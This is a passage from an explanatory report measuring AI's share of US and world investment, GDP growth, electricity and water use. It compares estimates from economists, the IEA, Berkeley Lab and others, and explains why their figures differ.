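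AI's share of GDP is the natural measure of how much of a country's yearly production AI takes up. But most of GDP is consumption, which people would not quickly give up for data centres. AI's share of business investment is a better measure of what kind of economy people are building, because this year's investment determines which factories, offices and machines exist later. It also shows a change sooner. A rise from 5% to 10% of business investment would be only about one percentage point of GDP, which is easy to miss.

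Cash flow shows whether the companies can pay for AI themselves. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the big five's capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. On the same trends, Alphabet's spending would overtake its cash flow in early 2027, and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027. Both companies already had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026, although Alphabet's also reflected a European fine and a large purchase of inventory. Amazon's free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion the year before (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life.

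A ratio above 100% means that the companies need outside money, not that machines have taken over their resources. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, forecasts that they will borrow much more, with private lending funds playing a rapidly growing role. Borrowing could slightly strengthen human control, since a company that has to borrow can't ignore sceptical investors as easily as one that funds AI from its own profits. Van Nieuwerburgh worries more that layers of leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies hide who will bear the losses.

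### Why spending is not growth

AI's share of spending can be very different from its share of economic growth, though news reports often move from one to the other. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $1 billion, and US GDP does not change.

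AI's contribution to GDP growth also depends on how much AI investment changes. If AI investment stayed at 2% of GDP for ten years, it would account for only 2% of growth. If it doubled from 1% to 2% of GDP within a year, it would add about one percentage point to that year's growth before subtracting imports, which is a lot for an economy that often grows by 2% or 3% a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, of which about $28 billion is for IT equipment, $11 billion for the facility and $2 billion for power infrastructure. As an illustration, if 80% of the IT equipment by value is imported and everything else is American, imports are $22.4 billion and building the campus adds $18.6 billion to US GDP, or 45% of its cost. The campus would add $27 billion if half of the IT equipment were imported, and $13 billion if all of it were. In the 80% case, an identical campus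 built the next year at the same cost would again add $18.6 billion to the level of GDP but nothing to its growth.

AI uses $41 billion of resources in every version of this example, so gross spending is the better numerator for measuring its resource use. US GDP is then a slightly odd denominator, because factories abroad did much of the work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy applied the import adjustment to US investment in information-processing equipment and software, a category that is about 4% of GDP and much broader than AI. In the first quarter of 2025, this investment added more than one percentage point to GDP growth before the adjustment, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported computers and parts. The adjusted contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average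 adjusted contribution at around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter.

The true contribution might be somewhat higher, because statisticians may record some AI servers as supplies that a business uses up, which GDP leaves out, and may miss part of what American chip designers earn on hardware made in Asia. Carpinelli and colleagues also added up what technology industries produced instead of what buyers spent. This gave about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025, but those industries also do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

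### Furman's 92%

In the best-known estimate, Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which made up 4% of GDP, was responsible for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Data center investment drives US economy growth*). Excluding this investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%.

Furman's calculation does not subtract imports, which is why it gives a much higher number than Carpinelli and colleagues found. It also divides by total GDP growth, which was small. BEA's estimates at the time had the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and growing at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. When total growth is that low, any category that grows strongly can account for most of it. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows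 that BEA has since revised the two quarters up to 0.1% and 4%. If the revisions left technology investment unchanged, they alone would cut Furman's 92% to roughly 70%.

Hill reported that Furman thought the economy would probably still have grown without AI, because interest rates would probably have been lower. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025* adds that, in Furman's view, lower rates and energy costs could have given other sectors a modest boost. The 92% is an accounting figure, but many people repeated it as a claim about what caused growth.

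Van Nieuwerburgh went further, telling Columbia Business School, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". The March draft of the financing paper says that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. But by the current estimate, growth that quarter was only 0.2% at an annual rate, so an item could account for all of it and still add almost nothing to GDP.

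As a warning signal, AI's share of economic growth therefore has the same weakness as data centres' share of new electricity use. It also has no sensible value when the economy shrinks.

BEA's newest accounts, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3% and list investment among the main contributors. BEA's first estimate, a month earlier, had investment in information-processing equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, points out that BEA built the 37.4% figure mainly from import data, and that trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth in the same quarter. The accounts therefore added much of the AI equipment to GDP as investment and subtracted it again as imports.

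### Counting what AI produces

Once a data centre opens, it also adds to GDP by selling services. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run, and that it rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. At those prices a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year or less, so yearly sales from new data centres could be about as large as the investment in them. This estimate relies on published rental prices, but big customers often negotiate their own contracts.

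Only some of those sales count directly towards GDP. If someone pays for a chatbot at home, the subscription counts as consumption. If a car company buys the same subscription for its staff, it is a business expense and shows up in GDP only through the value of the cars.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI economy*, propose tracking "AI GDP" as a separate category, much as Kulveit and colleagues recommended. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*, they put yearly spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion. After adjusting for quality, they find that AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. Quality adjustment counts a much more capable model at the same price as much more output, so AI GDP can grow far faster than spending on AI, and these growth rates don't mean that AI's share of the economy grew 26-fold each year.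 The dollar figure is the relevant one for measuring AI's share of income or spending. But the quality-adjusted figure may be closer to what matters for human control, since an AI system's influence depends more on what it can do than on what it costs.

### Spending and lasting capital

All the investment shares above are gross, so they count the replacement of old equipment as well as additions. The gap between gross and net investment is large for AI, because servers don't last long, and small for long-lived assets like houses. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

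Suppose that the servers in the $41 billion campus last six years, that everything else lasts 25, and that each loses the same amount of value every year. The campus then loses about $5.2 billion in the first year, or 13% of its value. Houses that last 50 years would lose 2%. After six years, about $10 billion of the campus's original value would be left, and the owner would have to spend another $28 billion on servers to keep it running, if server prices hadn't changed.

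AI's share of yearly investment overstates its share of accumulated capital because servers don't last as long as most other capital. If AI servers took 10% of all investment every year and lasted six years, while everything else lasted 30 years on average, servers would make up only about 2% of the country's capital once both stocks stabilized.

The six-year figure is an accounting estimate. Better chips could make today's servers obsolete sooner, and heat wears them out, but Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can move older chips to easier tasks. Lenders have long financed aircraft in a similar way, but Van Nieuwerburgh considers AI hardware riskier collateral because its economic life is shorter.

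Korinek's absorption includes what machines need for maintenance, so the right measure of it is gross spending, with depreciation left in. The short lives of AI servers make it easier for people to change their minds later. A dam or a motorway commits land for generations, but if a country stopped buying AI servers, most of its existing ones would reach the end of their planned lives within six years.

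### Does AI crowd out other investment?

AI projects crowd out other investment if they reduce it by competing for the same money, builders or materials and driving up their price.

Rindels and colleagues at Goldman Sachs looked for signs that AI investment was crowding out other spending, and found them in some places. The hyperscalers paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer of their own shares, and cut back on other technology investment. Businesses that buy AI services found about two thirds of the money by cutting other expenses, though the amounts were still small. Data centres had risen to 9% of private spending on non-residential buildings, but work on subsidised factories was winding down at the same time, which freed up builders. Nationally, Goldman saw only limited signs of crowding out in construction. 财联社 reports an estimate of about $50 billion in additional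 crowding out, which is less than a tenth of AI investment.

Housing is the most disputed case. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while AI investment rose sharply. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data centres had crowded out home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, instead blamed high mortgage rates and noted that housing investment had fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

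Both could be right. If AI investment heats up the economy, the central bank will keep interest rates higher than it otherwise would. Goldman found that the hyperscalers were willing to borrow despite high rates, but first-time home buyers may well not be. Higher rates would then slow home building and have little effect on data centres. Furman's point about interest rates relies on the same mechanism. But none of them estimates what mortgage rates would be without AI, and the 7.32% that American borrowers faced in October was slightly below the average of the past 50 years. Housing and data centres moved in opposite directions for a few quarters, which is weak evidence that one caused the other.

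Other investment held up well in the third quarter. Spending on industrial equipment grew at an annual rate of 24.7%, though some of that equipment may have been for data centres, and spending on research and development grew at 7.5%. The evidence that AI is crowding out other investment is stronger within technology. Carpinelli and colleagues report that in the second and third quarters of 2025, investment in computers grew at annual rates of 62% and 46%, while investment in other information-processing equipment shrank by 13% and 14%.

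### How a 2024 forecast has done

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner roughly projected that worldwide AI investment would grow from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Many readers found this absurd at the time.

Aschenbrenner's projection has held up well so far. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows hyperscaler spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. If 75% of the 2026 figure is for AI, the hyperscalers alone will spend over $580 billion on it, somewhat more than Aschenbrenner projected for the whole world. His projection grows 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2026, close to the 3.2-fold growth in Vanguard's figures.

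The later years of Aschenbrenner's path look much less likely. Spending would have to quadruple between 2026 and 2028 and again by 2030, when it would equal about a quarter of today's US GDP. Analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending levelled off like this, AI's share of GDP would begin to fall, because GDP would keep growing. Goldman's economists already think AI's boost to growth has peaked.

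However, analysts' forecasts have been too low before. Their average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies have also said they will spend significantly more in 2027.

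## AI's share of electricity and energy

An AI server draws electricity for about five years after a company buys it, so electricity use lags behind investment. Electricity use also reflects the running of existing machines, which investment figures leave out. AI-focused data centres used about half a percent of the world's electricity in 2025. That estimate is rough, and even for all US data centres, two figures published in 2026 differ by a factor of three.

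### How researchers make the estimates

The most detailed estimates start from the number of servers. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, use shipment figures for servers and AI chips from market research firms. To estimate how many are running in any year, they assume that an AI server lasts five years. They multiply the number of each type by its average power draw and by the 8,760 hours in a year, add the electricity used by storage and networking equipment, and scale up the total for cooling and electrical losses. The scaling factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The US average was 1.45 in 2024, so each kilowatt-hour used for computing required, on average, another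 0.45 kilowatt-hours for overhead.

Average power draw is the hardest part to estimate, because servers rarely run at full power. Suppose a server has a rated maximum of 10 kilowatts but draws 7 when working and 2 when idle. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time, so this one would average 6 kilowatts. They expect servers that answer users' requests to be busy only 20% of the time in 2030, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hours. The same server would then average 3 kilowatts, more than half of it drawn while idle.

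So the total depends heavily on a number few people outside the companies can check. Smith and colleagues set idle power at 20% of the rated maximum, based on laboratory measurements, but some industry experts told them it could reach 50% in commercial use. If the example server idled at 3 kilowatts and were busy 30% of the time, it would average 4.2 kilowatts, or 40% more. Changing both assumptions in this way in the Berkeley model raises the US total for 2030 by about a fifth, with the same number of machines.

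Other researchers list the data centres they can find, look up how much power each one can draw, and multiply that by an assumed average load. This avoids guessing which chips are inside, but it misses any site that is not on the list.

Meter readings would be better than either method. Utilities have them for each customer, and Ireland's statistics office publishes a metered national total for data centres. But even a perfectly accurate reading doesn't show whether the computers were running AI or other software.

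### World and US totals

The IEA estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of world electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Their consumption grew 17% to 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reported the same growth rate in July 2026, citing a study by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank. The IDCA's figure only weakly confirms the IEA's, because the IDCA used IEA data among its sources, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*.

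Several other estimates for 2025 are close to the IEA's. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates 447 terawatt-hours, and *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) reports 448 from a United Nations study. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which uses an inventory of about 6,700 sites, gives at least 485. It describes this as about 4% of global electricity consumption, which must be a mistake, since 485 terawatt-hours is 1.7% of the IEA's total.

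The Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates much higher data centre demand than the IEA. Canary Media reports the institute's estimate for American data centres as nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025, and BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites the Energy Institute's finding that the United States accounted for 40% of world data centre demand. Together these imply a world total of about 780 terawatt-hours, 60% above the IEA's. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. For example, the IEA excluded cryptocurrency mining from its data centre total, and the roughly 110 terawatt-hours it estimated for mining in 2022 would account for about a third of the gap.

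Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which works out at about 234 and 302 terawatt-hours. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* gives US government totals of 4,195 terawatt-hours for 2025 and a forecast 4,248 for 2026. Data centres' share would then be 5.6% in 2025 and 7.1% in 2026. Both shares are partly forecasts, because the main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025.

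The 2025 figure is consistent with the IEA's finding that US electricity demand grew by 2% that year and that data centres contributed around half of the increase, or about 41 terawatt-hours. In the Berkeley model, data centre demand grew by 42 terawatt-hours. The two groups use similar methods, so they could share the same errors.

### How much of it is AI

The IEA classifies each data centre as either AI-focused or not. It estimates that AI-focused data centres used roughly 30% of all data centre electricity in 2025 and will use about half in 2030. Smith and colleagues classify individual servers, which is more precise because a single building can hold both AI and non-AI servers.

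In 2024, 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in American data centres contained AI chips. Servers with custom AI chips, such as Google's, drew an average of 950 watts. If all 4.2 million had drawn that much, they would have used 35 terawatt-hours over the year, or 40 with their cooling, which is about a fifth of the electricity used by American data centres. The real figure is probably higher, because servers with eight graphics chips draw far more than 950 watts.

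Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of US data centre electricity by 2030. This excludes the electricity used to cool the servers and lost in supplying them with power. Buildings that house AI equipment are efficient, with a projected PUE of about 1.14, and including this overhead raises AI's share to roughly 62%. The large amount of networking equipment that AI needs would add a few percentage points. On Smith and colleagues' central forecast, AI would then use more than 7% of US electricity in 2030.

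Some of the errors in this split have a known direction. Smith and colleagues use worldwide data on custom chips but assign all of the chips to the United States, which overstates American AI use because Google runs some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Counting AI software that runs on ordinary servers as conventional computing has the opposite effect.

Smith and colleagues also estimate that training made up about 35% of AI servers' power draw in 2024, and they expect it to fall to 20% in 2030. The rest is inference, or running trained models. Inference includes requests from other software as well as from people, and the electricity estimates don't separate the two, so the forecast doesn't show a shift towards serving people.

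### Why one US figure is 1.8% and another is 6%

In November 2026, Edwards reported in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* that the largest American data centres use around 1.8% of the country's electricity. Four months earlier, Storrow had reported the IDCA's figure of 6%. The two figures measure different things, so they are not rival estimates.

The 1.8% comes from *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026). They identified 403 hyperscale sites, checked them against satellite images and found an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, for a total of 16.1 gigawatts. They assumed that the sites draw 58% of capacity on average. Multiplying 16.1 gigawatts by 0.58 and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 82 terawatt-hours.

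The IDCA counts 67.7 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, 43% of them in the United States, which is about 29 gigawatts. It estimates that American data centres use 256 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which is what 29.2 gigawatts would use running at full power all year.

| | Guidi and colleagues | IDCA |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres counted | 403 hyperscale sites | all types |
| Capacity | 16.1 GW | 29.2 GW |
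| Average load | 58% (assumed) | 100% (implied) |
| Average power draw | 9.3 GW | 29.2 GW |
| Electricity per year | 82 TWh | 256 TWh |
| Share as published | 1.8% | 6% |
| Share of 4,195 TWh | 2.0% | 6.1% |

The IDCA's electricity figure is 3.1 times that of Guidi and colleagues at Harvard, because the IDCA counts 1.8 times as much capacity and assumes a load 1.7 times as high. If Guidi and colleagues had assumed full load, their 403 sites would have used 141 terawatt-hours, or 3.4% of US electricity. The choice of national total matters little. They divided by roughly 4,560 terawatt-hours, which is on the high side, and using the same total for both estimates would raise their share from 1.8% to 2%.

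No data centre runs at full power all year. Guidi and colleagues considered average loads between 48% and 70% of capacity, which give 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. Applying 58% to the IDCA's 29.2 gigawatts gives only 148 terawatt-hours, well below the Berkeley estimate for 2024. The IDCA's gigawatts may therefore already be average draw rather than capacity, or its list may miss many sites. If the 29.2 gigawatts is average draw, it comes to about 256 terawatt-hours a year, within 10% of the 234 terawatt-hours that the server count implies for 2025.

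The 6% is therefore a reasonable figure for all American data centres, and the 1.8% for only part of them. Guidi and colleagues began with 675 hyperscale sites but could not determine the size of 272. They estimate that the remaining 403 use 56–82% of all hyperscale electricity, and cite IEA figures showing that hyperscale sites use about 60% of US data centre electricity. The same team's *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covered 2,132 data centres of all kinds and gave a share of over 4%. An earlier draft on the 403 sites, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), gave at least 2.1%.

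Neither figure measures AI's share. Guidi and colleagues write that their data cannot separate AI from general-purpose computing. Both figures are also national averages, which hide differences between states. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that hyperscale sites alone use 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states.

People make the same mistake when they convert announced gigawatts into electricity use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about 50% of the grid capacity they reserve, because they need a lot of backup equipment and have to allow for maintenance. At that rate, the 50 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh counted in the United States in early 2026 would use 219 terawatt-hours a year. Assuming full load would give 438 terawatt-hours.

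### Choosing a denominator

The table compares data centres' electricity use in 2025 with several totals.

| Total | Data centres' share, 2025 |
|---|---|
| World energy supply | about 0.3% |
| World electricity | 1.7% |
| Energy in the food that people eat | 5–6% |
| Growth in world electricity use | 8–9% |
| US electricity | 5.6% |
| Growth in US electricity use | about half |

The energy figure, 0.3%, is low because electricity makes up only about a fifth of the world's energy supply, as BOFIT notes. Most of the rest is fuel for vehicles, heating and industry. The figure somewhat understates the share of fuel burned, since coal and gas plants lose much of their fuel's energy as heat.

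The world and the United States differ most in how much of the growth in electricity use comes from data centres. Data centres were a minor part of the world's growth because China alone accounted for 58% of it. In the United States, where demand had barely risen for a decade, they were the largest single cause of growth. Their share of US growth looks smaller over a longer period. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres will account for 33% of it between 2024 and 2030, if other demand grows as fast as grid planners expect.

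Data centres' share of new power plants would be a good measure of what a country is building for, but it is hard to calculate because a plant on a shared grid doesn't serve any particular customer. Contracts give a hint of that share. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power that year, and had conditional agreements to buy from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024. But governments and utilities also buy renewable power, and most of those reactors don't exist yet, so these figures measure who is willing to sign early rather than who gets the electricity.

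Comparing AI's energy use with the energy in people's food most closely resembles Korinek's models, where people and machines each absorb what they need to keep going. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) adds food to national energy statistics so that they count human workers as well as machines. It uses a world average of 2,500 kilocalories a day per person, or 2.9 kilowatt-hours. This comes to about 1,060 kilowatt-hours a year, or 8,700 terawatt-hours for 8.2 billion people. Data centres used as much energy in 2025 as 460 million people get from food in a year, and AI-focused data centres used as much as about 140 million people do.

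The 340 million people in the United States eat food containing roughly 360 terawatt-hours of energy a year, assuming they each eat the world average. The country's data centres used about 234 terawatt-hours of electricity. If the Berkeley forecast is right, their electricity use will pass the energy in the population's food in 2027.

That crossing would have no practical meaning by itself, because people can't eat electricity and data centres don't take food from anyone by using it. Growing, shipping and cooking food also takes far more energy than the food contains, and people in rich countries use many times their food energy in heating and transport. When Contucci and colleagues add food to the energy accounts of advanced economies, the totals hardly change. The comparison does show that the energy needed to run the machines is no longer tiny next to the food energy people need to live,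 which a figure of 0.3% of all energy would not suggest.

### Why efficiency has not stopped the growth

Data centres did far more work over the 2010s, but their electricity use barely rose. This was because chips improved and companies moved their computing from inefficient in-house server rooms to large, well-run sites. Guidi and colleagues cite estimates that companies' internal data centres used more than 60% of server electricity in 2014 and nearly 10% in 2023.

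That move can't be repeated, and improvements in cooling can save little more electricity, at least for AI. The US average PUE for AI equipment was 1.145 in 2024. A site at that level would save less than 13% of its electricity if its overhead fell to zero.

Further savings have to come mostly from chips and software, where progress has been cutting the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. However, the IEA reports that generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. A user who moves from simple questions to a task that needs a thousand times the energy cancels out three years of tenfold annual improvement. Smith and colleagues similarly find that each generation of chips does more computing per unit of energy, but companies buy so many that their electricity use still rises.

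Electricity use can overstate AI's influence as well as understate it. If companies use efficiency savings to run longer reasoning, AI's share of electricity could rise a lot without AI taking over any new decisions.

### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of how much electricity the world's data centres will use in 2030 are fairly close together. The United Nations study forecasts 935 terawatt-hours. The IEA forecast 950 in April 2026 and had raised that to about 1,000 by November. Gartner forecasts over 1,200 and expects the grid to fall short of what new data centres need.

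Forecasts for the United States differ much more. Smith and colleagues project 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Their estimate could be as low as 521 or as high as 843 (9.5–15.3%) if all their uncertainties push it in the same direction. They cite roughly 390 to 800 from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and about 430 from the IEA in 2025.

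The Berkeley forecast and the IEA's world forecast seem hard to reconcile. If American data centres used 649 of the world's 950 terawatt-hours, electricity use by data centres elsewhere could grow by only about 50 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030. In the IEA's 2025 projection, the United States accounted for about 45% of the world total. At that share, 649 terawatt-hours in the United States would mean over 1,400 worldwide, about 4.5% of world electricity instead of 3%.

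Much of the disagreement is about what will limit AI's growth. Smith and colleagues count the servers that market researchers expect companies to buy, and do not model shortages of grid power or changes in the supply of parts. The IEA thinks such bottlenecks have made the highest near-term forecasts less likely, though it thinks growth could be faster after 2030. The IEA's argument seems stronger for the next few years, since a server without a grid connection uses no electricity. But hyperscalers have kept spending more than analysts expected, and some are building their own power plants rather than relying on the grid.

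The 11.8% also depends on a high forecast for total US consumption of about 5,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would take growth of 5% a year from 2024. Consumption grew by 2% in 2025, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts close to 2% again in 2026. If the total grew by 3% a year after that, data centres' 649 terawatt-hours would be nearly 14% of it. Even then, the electricity left for all other uses would be about 6% higher than in 2024, so data centres' share could nearly triple without leaving less for everyone else, at least nationally.

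Long-range forecasts have a poor record. Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use* describes a 2017 estimate that data centres could reach more than a fifth of the world's total energy use by 2030. Even if that figure referred only to electricity, it would be about seven times the share the IEA now expects. Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) reports a study that blamed such errors on analysts who projected growth in computing but left out gains in efficiency.

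Recent forecasts have been more accurate, with some luck. Data centres' electricity use grew in 2025 as the IEA had projected, and in a year and a half the IEA has raised its forecast for 2030 only from 945 to about 1,000 terawatt-hours. In December 2024, the Berkeley laboratory forecast 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, and its new central figure of 464 is near the middle of that range. But the laboratory had overestimated its starting point. Its revised figure for 2024 is at the bottom of the earlier range, because companies received fewer graphics chips than the old data showed and probably use their inference servers less than it had assumed.

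The chip forecasts behind these numbers are less stable than the totals. Market researchers have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising their revenue forecasts, because companies are buying fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Smith (2025), in slides on that earlier Berkeley report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, wrote that forecasters can look at chip orders and buildings under construction for the next three or four years, and that anything later is much more speculative. A 2030 forecast made in 2026 is at the edge of that range.

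### Power that the grid does not see

Many developers no longer want to wait for a grid connection. By the research firm Cleanview's count, a third of planned American data centres would generate power on site, mainly from gas (E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). The IEA expects around 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If those plants ran at 60% of capacity, they would produce 79 to 142 terawatt-hours a year, or 12–22% of the Berkeley forecast.

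Statistics based on what utilities sell would miss electricity generated on site at data centres, making their share look too low. Estimates based on server counts include it, since a server draws the same power whatever its source. But if the data centre figure includes on-site power and the national total does not, the share will be too high.

On-site power also makes capacity figures harder to interpret. The IEA finds that a data centre needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to run reliably on its own gas plant, because AI workloads swing sharply and machines need maintenance. Such a data centre would therefore account for a larger share of a country's new generating capacity than of its electricity use. Much of this on-site capacity is still only planned. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

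### Reporting rules

Companies know how much electricity their data centres use, so governments could replace much of this guesswork by requiring them to report it. The European Union has gone furthest. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, starting in September 2024. The public sees only combined figures, and the original reporting requirements had no entry for AI.

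American researchers still work without such data. In June 2026 Guidi and colleagues wrote that operators typically do not disclose details about their sites, and Smith and colleagues relied on commercial market research and conversations with industry experts. When the Harvard study came out in November, Guidi said that there was still "very little facility-level information" about data centres' environmental footprint. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

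Separate figures for servers with AI chips would help measure AI's share more than any other addition to any of these rules. Operators already track these servers closely because they cost so much. Regular figures on how busy the servers are and how much power they draw when idle would also help, since assumptions about those two things can together change a national forecast by more than 100 terawatt-hours.

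## AI's share of water and land

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and many data centres get rid of that heat by evaporating water. Most power plants evaporate water too. Estimates of this water use vary even more than estimates of electricity use, partly because people use the same words for very different quantities.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Water withdrawal is the water people take from a river, lake or aquifer. Water consumption is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. Many power plants draw in river water, warm it and release it, so they consume far less than they withdraw. Figures in the US Geological Survey's *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20* show that fuel-burning and nuclear plants consume 3.5% of the fresh water they withdraw, while crop irrigation consumes 72%. Data centres are more like farms.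 *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiled data on 65 large sites around the world and found that a typical site consumes 74% of what it withdraws.

Direct water use happens at the data centre, and indirect use happens at the power plants that supply it. Embodied use, at chip factories and elsewhere in the supply chain, is the least studied. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, reviews 31 studies and gives a formula for direct and indirect use:

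water = computing electricity × (WUE + PUE × water per kilowatt-hour generated)

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment draws. PUE accounts for cooling and electrical losses. With a WUE of 0.36 litres, a PUE of 1.45 and power plants that consume 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, each kilowatt-hour of computing consumes about 2 litres of water, four fifths of it at power plants.

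The formula also shows the trade-off in using dry coolers, which work like a car radiator instead of evaporating water. They cut a site's WUE almost to zero but have usually raised its PUE, and the extra electricity moves some of the water use to power plants.

### US water shares

The most widely used estimate of US data centres' water consumption comes from the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites the laboratory's findings that data centres directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons in 2023 (a US gallon is 3.8 litres) and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) gives 17 to 19 billion gallons for current direct consumption. Irrigation, public supply and power plants together consume about 30 trillion gallons a year,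 so data centres' direct consumption is roughly 0.06% of that total and their indirect consumption roughly 0.7%.

The 211 billion gallons seems too high to be power plant cooling alone. US fuel-burning and nuclear plants consume about 1.06 trillion gallons of fresh water a year. If the 211 billion were all for cooling, data centres would account for 20% of that total, although they used only 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. Most of the difference is probably evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Analysts disagree about how much of it to attribute to electricity, since reservoirs also store irrigation water and control floods, and the land would have lost some water even without a dam. Masanet shows that this choice alone can change the estimated water consumption of US hydropower from 4.3 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour.

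A simpler method is to multiply the power plants' water consumption by data centres' share of electricity. At the 5.6% share implied by Smith and colleagues, this gives 59 billion gallons for 2025. Bluefield Research, a market research firm, estimates 54 billion, according to Megaproject. In *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi and Dominici (2026) modelled 472 sites that use about half of all data centre electricity. They estimate that these sites indirectly consume 34 billion gallons, excluding hydropower, which is also consistent with a total of 60 to 70 billion for all data centres.

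| US data centres' water | Billion gallons a year | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed on site | 17–19 | 0.06% of consumption |
| Consumed by power plants, without reservoirs | 54–59 | 0.2% of consumption |
| Consumed by power plants, Berkeley estimate | 211 | 0.7% of consumption |
| Withdrawn on site | 23–26 | 0.03% of withdrawals |
| Withdrawn by power plants | about 1,700 | 2% of withdrawals |

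The withdrawal rows are based on the assumptions that data centres consume 74% of the water they withdraw and account for 5.6% of power plants' withdrawals. The national totals leave out industry, mining and livestock, which account for about a tenth of withdrawals, so all the shares are slightly too high.

Chip factories add little to the US total. The entire US semiconductor industry uses about 59 billion gallons a year, or 0.07% of the country's freshwater withdrawals, and only part of that is for AI. But most AI chips come from Taiwan, so a US share leaves out most of the water used to make them.

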